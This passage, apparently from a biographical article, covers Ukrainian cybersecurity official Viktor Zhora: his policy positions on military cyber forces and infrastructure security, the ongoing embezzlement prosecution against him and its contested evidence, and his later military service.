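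One solution is to put hackers under military command. Ukraine had no cyber force while Zhora was in office, and he gave this as his reason for saying little about hacking in the 2023 counteroffensive. He said various security and defence agencies had some cyber capabilities, particularly for gathering intelligence. When he left office, he regretted that Ukraine had still not established a cyber force by law.

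Parliament received a bill on 23 December 2024, thirteen months after his departure, that would make the Cyber Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. They would answer directly to the commander-in-chief and conduct reconnaissance and military operations in cyberspace. Parliament passed the bill at first reading in October 2025, and in March 2026 its drafters added bonuses for successful operations and a civilian "cyber resistance". In June, parliamentary staff declared the text ready for a second reading, but parliament had not voted by 23 June, according to BlackSeaNews' *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС* (2026).

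On 10 November the serviceman Viktor Taran (2026), in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону*, complained that the bill was still stalled. He was annoyed that parliament had just given first-reading approval to a space force that did not yet exist, while military cyber units had been carrying out offensive operations since February 2022 without a proper legal basis. He estimated that these units did $220 million in direct damage to Russia in 2025 and more than $1.5 billion in indirect damage, but did not explain how the figures were calculated.

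One argument for the law is that it would reduce rivalry between Ukrainian institutions. Oleksandr Fediienko, a member of parliament, said they sometimes compete with each other in cyberspace, and he expected a single command to coordinate them. The law could also clarify the status of volunteers, depending on its details. The bill provides for a cyber reserve of civilian IT specialists, and people who serve in the armed forces under command have a much clearer status than people who follow a Telegram channel. But members of a civilian "cyber resistance" outside the forces could be left with a status as unclear as before.

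### Rules for suppliers and separate networks

At home, Zhora mainly argued for security standards. His agency wrote guidelines for critical infrastructure based on the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Cabinet approved its model for organising the country's cyber defence at the end of 2021. But many of the suppliers through which hackers gained access had no comparable duties. In his November 2023 interview with The Record, Zhora argued that a commercial company without any obligations could be an easy target, and said the agency had proposed legislation to hold these suppliers to the same requirements as the infrastructure they served.

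He also wanted an "air gap", or physical isolation, between office computers and the systems that run industrial equipment, so that an intruder who got in through an employee's email could not reach the circuit breakers. He called this the main principle for building such companies' infrastructure.

The obvious objection to binding rules is the cost. Zhora acknowledged in June 2023 that private owners held most of Ukraine's critical infrastructure and needed money, time and skilled staff to meet the requirements. Even donated security software had licences that needed renewing. A small supplier would presumably find this harder than a power company would, and if it gave up the work, its customers might not find a replacement.

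Air gaps have practical limits too. A telemetry company, like the one whose hacking he discussed with The Record, carries readings out of industrial systems. Isolated equipment also needs occasional software updates, and a compromised supplier can include malicious code in them. This is a good reason to want both measures. His proposal was meant to cover suppliers like the software makers that Sandworm was using in March 2024 to reach utilities.

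Zhora said in 2022 that no system could be fully protected, so defenders had to prevent attacks where they could and otherwise restore services quickly, with as little disruption to the public as possible. He cited Ukrtelecom, a large internet provider that was back in service less than a day after an attack. His agency also ran a national backup centre. This approach works well against wipers but does much less against the espionage he saw growing in 2023, because restoring a system does not undo the theft of secrets.

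Part of the common defence Zhora called for in 2022 now exists. By June 2026 Ukraine had access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which lets it call in vetted private companies to contain a large attack and restore systems. The reserve is narrower than the "common shield" he had in mind, but it fits his emphasis on recovery.

### Think-tank work since 2023

Zhora has stayed in the field since leaving government. V2 Security lists him as co-founder and deputy chairman of the Center for Expert Research and Modeling, a non-governmental Ukrainian security think tank, and as a board member of the ICE Task Force, a cybersecurity think tank. The task force issued a report with the SSSCIP, his former agency, in May 2025. He joined the army the same year. Artificial intelligence was among the listed subjects of a talk of his in June 2025, but his long interviews of June 2022, June 2023 and November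 2023 contain no statement on its use in cyber operations.

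## Dismissal, the procurement case and military service, 2023–2026

On 20 November 2023, the Cabinet of Ministers dismissed Zhora and the head of the SSSCIP, Yurii Shchyhol. Taras Melnychuk, a senior Cabinet official, announced the decision on Telegram. Shchyhol's first deputy, Dmytro Makovskyi, became interim head. The same day, anti-corruption investigators served notices of suspicion on both dismissed men and four other people. Under Ukrainian law, a notice of suspicion formally makes a person a suspect, but it comes before an indictment and is not a finding of guilt.

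A spokesperson for Shchyhol disputed that the government had fired the two men and said they had resigned so the investigation could proceed, according to CyberScoop's *Senior Ukrainian cybersecurity officials sacked amid corruption probe*. Both versions may be partly true, since the Cabinet can still dismiss an official who has offered to resign. Zhora declined to comment that day. The SSSCIP said it had given investigators all the necessary information and asked people not to accuse its officers before a court had ruled. In a further statement, reported by Babel, the agency said that the purchases were lawful and that buying protection for state registers was complex and took training to analyse.

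Ukraine was seeking to join the European Union, and its government had already removed a defence minister and a senior intelligence official while trying to show that it was tackling corruption. Zhora's case attracted more attention abroad than most because he was already well known there.

### The charge and the alleged scheme

In Ukraine, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates high-level corruption, the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes it, and the High Anti-Corruption Court (HACC) tries the cases. The charge against Zhora falls under Article 191, part 5, of the Criminal Code, which covers taking property on an especially large scale by abusing an official position. The penalty is seven to twelve years in prison, with confiscation of property and a ban of up to three years on holding certain posts.

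In its first statement on the case, NABU (2023) alleged that the owner of a group of companies worked with SSSCIP executives between 2020 and 2022 to steal money meant for equipment and software. They allegedly classified the purchases as secret to avoid open bidding, so that two companies the owner controlled would win. A state enterprise under the SSSCIP paid those companies more than UAH 285 million. NABU put the real value of the software at UAH 223 million and alleged that the suspects took the difference of more than UAH 62 million through company accounts abroad.

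The businessman is Roman Koval, a former business partner of Zhora's. The two companies are Inside Solutions and Sember Trade, and the state enterprise is Ukrainian Special Systems. The software, now known as Diia.Engine, was a platform for building secure state registers. EPAM Systems, an American software company, developed it.

The prosecutor set out the alleged scheme in court on 30 July 2026. The fullest account of the speech is *Embezzlement Case at the State Service of Special Communications* (2026), by Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption organisation that monitors the HACC. According to the prosecutor, Koval formed the group in late 2020 and helped to get Zhora appointed, Zhora then brought in Shchyhol, and the two recruited Artur Vitrenko, the director general of the state enterprise. The prosecutor also alleged that Vitrenko gave instructions to his deputy, Yurii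 Maistruk, and that Koval's accountant, Zoia Perepelytsia, handled the contracts and payments.

For the first purchase, in 2021, the group allegedly learned that EPAM already had a suitable product, wrote the technical requirements to match it and classified the tender as "Secret". Inside Solutions won and immediately subcontracted the work to EPAM. The state had paid a 30 percent advance, so Inside Solutions could pay EPAM without using its own money, and a fixed exchange rate in the deal guaranteed its profit. The participants then allegedly signed sham contracts with foreign companies, one of them Hungarian, for components that EPAM's product already contained. The prosecutor alleged that Koval, Zhora and others passed the resulting difference to Shchyhol.

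The second purchase was an upgrade of the same platform. Koval, Shchyhol and Zhora allegedly planned it in late 2021 and early 2022, with Sember Trade as the new intermediary. They allegedly added expert assessment and configuration to the budget, although the state enterprise's own staff could have done that work. After the invasion began, Shchyhol obtained money from the Cabinet's reserve fund and assigned UAH 180 million to the project.

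To justify secrecy this time, Maistruk allegedly put the address of a "Secret" facility in the specifications, though the facility existed only on paper. He asked several other firms for offers, but they declined because the deadlines were unrealistically short. Sember Trade won the contract with an offer of UAH 174.9 million and hired EPAM as a subcontractor for $3.6 million.

### What the numbers mean

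The state enterprise paid UAH 285 million for software that was allegedly worth UAH 223 million. The disputed UAH 62 million, which allegedly went missing, is about 22 percent of what the enterprise paid and a markup of about 28 percent on the software's alleged value. Press reports have confused the two percentages.

Transparency International Ukraine also reports that the first purchase "siphoned" more than UAH 113 million from the budget. This figure is more likely to be the full price of the first contract than the alleged profit, because the whole case concerns UAH 62 million. Added to the UAH 174.9 million for the second contract, it comes to about UAH 288 million, close to NABU's total.

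The gap in the second contract is harder to calculate because it depends on the exchange rate. At the rate of about 36 hryvnias to the dollar that the Kyiv Independent used in November 2023, EPAM's $3.6 million was worth about UAH 130 million, about UAH 45 million less than the state's price. The gap would be larger at the rate before the July 2022 devaluation. At either rate, the gap is the margin of the intermediary, Sember Trade, before any costs of its own. One of the main questions the court has to decide is whether Sember Trade had real costs.

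### The evidence against Zhora

The prosecution accuses Zhora of using his position to get the technical documents and budgets approved, and of helping to classify the purchases without good reason. At a hearing in November 2023, investigators said they had found the suspects' Threema messages on Zhora's phone, Antoniuk reported in *Second top Ukrainian cyber official arrested amid corruption probe*. The messages referred to the SSSCIP as "kolkhoz", a Soviet collective farm, to Koval as "Yoda", and to Shchyhol as "Bird", probably because his surname means "goldfinch". But in 2026 the prosecutor gave Shchyhol's code name as "Phoenix".

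The content of the messages matters more than the use of Threema or nicknames. Threema is not suspicious in itself, since Ukrainian officials used it for ordinary work, and colleagues may give each other nicknames for fun. According to dev.ua's *Former Deputy Head of the State Special Communications Service, Suspected of Misappropriation*, NABU later released a video of the correspondence, which included a discussion of how difficult it was to transport 22 kilograms of cash. That message could be damaging if prosecutors can show who wrote it and connect the cash to these contracts, but the published accounts do not attribute it to Zhora.

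NABU also alleges that Koval used his connections at the SSSCIP to have "a loyal person" appointed as deputy head to oversee procurement. The alleged scheme began in 2020, before Zhora took office in January 2021. If the appointment was part of the plan, prosecutors can place him in it from the beginning; otherwise, they have to show when and how he joined.

His long experience and the government's wider hiring of digital deputies could also explain his appointment innocently. A past business connection with Koval would have been a good reason to keep Zhora away from decisions about Koval's companies, but it does not prove that he agreed to steal. The prosecution's account also has a gap. If Shchyhol joined the group after Zhora, as prosecutors allege, someone else must have helped Koval arrange the appointment.

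The published accounts give conflicting dates. NABU gives 2020–2022. Transparency International Ukraine reports that the group formed in late 2020 and began to carry out the plan right after Zhora's appointment, but also that the plan ran from late 2021 to 2023. The later dates may belong to the second contract, or they may be a mistake.

### The defence

Zhora has said little about the case in public. He told The Record in 2023 that he was confident he could defend his name, and on Facebook he dismissed NABU's material as "PR instead of evidence". He was objecting to how the bureau publicised the case and did not explain the messages, though he may have had good legal reasons not to discuss them outside court.

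Most of the detailed defence comes from lawyers for other defendants, especially Shchyhol's. The news outlet DSnews presents it in two articles that clearly favour the defence, *ВАКС відмовляє НАБУ* (July 2026) and *Маніпуляції замість складу злочину* (September 2026). The lawyers say the contracts followed the special procedure for purchases involving state secrets. They say the price covered much more than software, including configuration, a system to protect the information, connections to more than 300 state registers, a state expert assessment and staff training. They also say only specialists with security clearance could do this work.

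Unnamed market specialists cited by DSnews say such services usually cost 20 to 50 percent of the software's price. Here the services made up 22 percent of the contracts, or 28 percent of the software's price, which is within that range. The July article compares the range with the 22 percent figure instead, and the September article wrongly calls 28 percent a share of the contracts. The total price is therefore plausible, but this does not show that Koval's companies did the work. Even an ordinary markup could be a loss to the state if the state enterprise's own employees could have done the work, as the prosecutor says.

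The lawyers argue that EPAM, a leading international company, developed a real product that the state received and uses, so the deal was not fictitious and caused no direct loss. The prosecution accepts that EPAM supplied software but objects to the price and the intermediaries, so this argument is weaker than it would be against a charge that the state had paid for nothing.

The dispute over the other suppliers is more central to the case. Shchyhol's lawyers say investigators looked at the contract with EPAM and ignored companies that had developed separate components. They name Winso AS Kft., White Byte Kft. (Kft. is the Hungarian abbreviation for a limited company) and Avitek Inc. They also say the forensic accountants' terms of reference left out these components and other equipment. The prosecution describes contracts with Hungarian and American companies as a way of moving money out.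 Evidence of what these companies delivered, and whether EPAM's product already included it, should help settle the dispute. If the components were real and separate, the UAH 62 million figure is too high.

The lawyers make several complaints about the investigation:

- **The phone.** Detectives did not add Shchyhol's phone to the case file, only records of photographs of it, which the lawyers call incomplete and altered. They also say that detectives twice recorded an inspection of the phone while it was in a sealed bag.
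- **Witnesses.** The lawyers accuse a NABU detective of pressing witnesses to give convenient testimony, and say investigators prevented the defence from collecting evidence.
- **EPAM's documents.** Shchyhol's side complains that investigators never obtained information from the American parent company and dealt only with its Ukrainian firms. Perepelytsia's lawyer told the court that the prosecution had accepted all of EPAM's documents as fact.

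The complaint about Shchyhol's phone could help him more than Zhora. Investigators reported finding the Threema correspondence on Zhora's phone, so those messages might remain in evidence even if the court rejected everything from Shchyhol's phone. The two complaints about EPAM are compatible if the documents came from the Ukrainian firms.

DSnews' articles seem to disagree on how the state enterprise bought the software. The first refers to a special procedure for secret contracts, the second to tenders. They could both be true, since the prosecutor says the enterprise held a formal tender but invited offers only from chosen firms. It is harder to tell whether the secrecy was necessary. The design of a system that protects hundreds of state registers could reasonably be secret even if the underlying product is well known, but secrecy would be much harder to defend for a facility that existed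 only on paper.

### Custody, bail and the road to trial

On 27 November 2023 the HACC ordered that Zhora be held for two months unless he posted bail of UAH 10 million, about $276,000 at the time. He was released on bail, according to UNN's *Ex-deputy head of the State Service for Special Communications and Information Security*. The court had set bail of UAH 25 million for Shchyhol and UAH 50 million for Koval, and both also left custody. The court later cut Zhora's bail to UAH 5,450,400, according to UNN's *Court almost halves bail for ex-deputy head of the State Service*.

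After completing the investigation, NABU opened the case file to the defence. In July 2025 an indictment against five people, including Zhora, went to court. Prosecutors had moved the case against the sixth suspect, who was on the wanted list, into separate proceedings, according to UNN's *Case of former head of State Special Communications Service Shchyhol*.

Accounts of the first hearing differ. One DSnews article dates it to 6 July 2025, a Sunday. The other says the court scheduled it for 17 July but repeatedly postponed it. In Transparency International Ukraine's *HACC Moves to Trial in Special Communication Service Embezzlement Case* (2026), the independent court monitors date the first preparatory hearing to 29 July. The 17 July hearing probably did not take place. DSnews says the preparatory stage effectively began only on 3 November.

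This stage took 35 sessions and ended on 5 June 2026. DSnews finds the number suspicious and argues that a flawless prosecution case would have needed far fewer. The monitors attribute it to defendants and their lawyers repeatedly failing to appear. DSnews also reports that the judges rejected the prosecution's motions and granted several defence requests to obtain evidence. Those requests were a success for the defence, but granting them did not mean the court had found that investigators broke the law, and it still sent the case to trial.

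Opening statements began on 30 July 2026, when Perepelytsia's lawyer called the whole case fabricated and described her work as routine accounting. The court was due to continue on 4 August. On 8 September, DSnews reported that the trial on the merits was under way.

### Military service and the hearings

In August 2025 Zhora wrote on Facebook that he had joined Ukraine's security and defence forces more than a month earlier. That means he enlisted at about the time his case went to court. He said he had no faith in the occupiers' "security guarantees" and that Ukrainians would not give up their land. Shchyhol had announced in 2024 that he was working for military intelligence.

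By the summer of 2026 Zhora was serving in a combat zone. The court could not hand him the indictment in person, so it arranged to read the full text to him by video link. The connection kept failing, and the court spent five hearings after the end of the preparatory stage trying to read it. This delayed the opening statements by several weeks, but it accounts for little of the earlier delay, which the monitors blame on absences among the defendants and lawyers generally.

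The HACC can suspend proceedings against a defendant who is at the front. Transparency International Ukraine's *The “Perks” Case* (2026) describes one such suspension in an unrelated bribery case in August 2026, after a military unit said it could not ensure that its soldier would attend. The soldier's lawyer supported the suspension. In Zhora's case, the judges kept trying the video link and started the trial.

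### The drone case and a false report of a conviction

A second corruption case at the SSSCIP is easy to confuse with Zhora's. In October 2025 NABU and SAPO alleged that officials had bought drones for the armed forces at inflated prices between May and September 2023, when Zhora was still deputy head. In August 2026 they raised the alleged loss from UAH 90 million to UAH 254 million and named a fifth suspect, who they said controlled the private companies involved.

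Neither announcement mentions Zhora. NABU's *Corruption in defense sector* says that the head of an SSSCIP department devised the plan, and lists the first four suspects as two SSSCIP officials and two company representatives. EMPR's *NABU Uncovers $2.2 Million Corruption Scheme in Ukraine’s Defense Drone Procurement* identifies the "deputy head" in the case as the deputy head of the department rather than of the SSSCIP.

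A version of Zhora's English Wikipedia article made a more serious error by calling him a convicted felon and giving his bail as UAH 62 million. No court is known to have convicted him, and UAH 62 million is the sum that prosecutors say the whole group stole. Another copy of the article opens by describing him as a cybersecurity expert serving at the front, without mentioning a conviction. NABU (2026) could also mislead readers with its statement that the former SSSCIP head and his deputy "will also face a verdict", which refers to a decision the court had yet to make.
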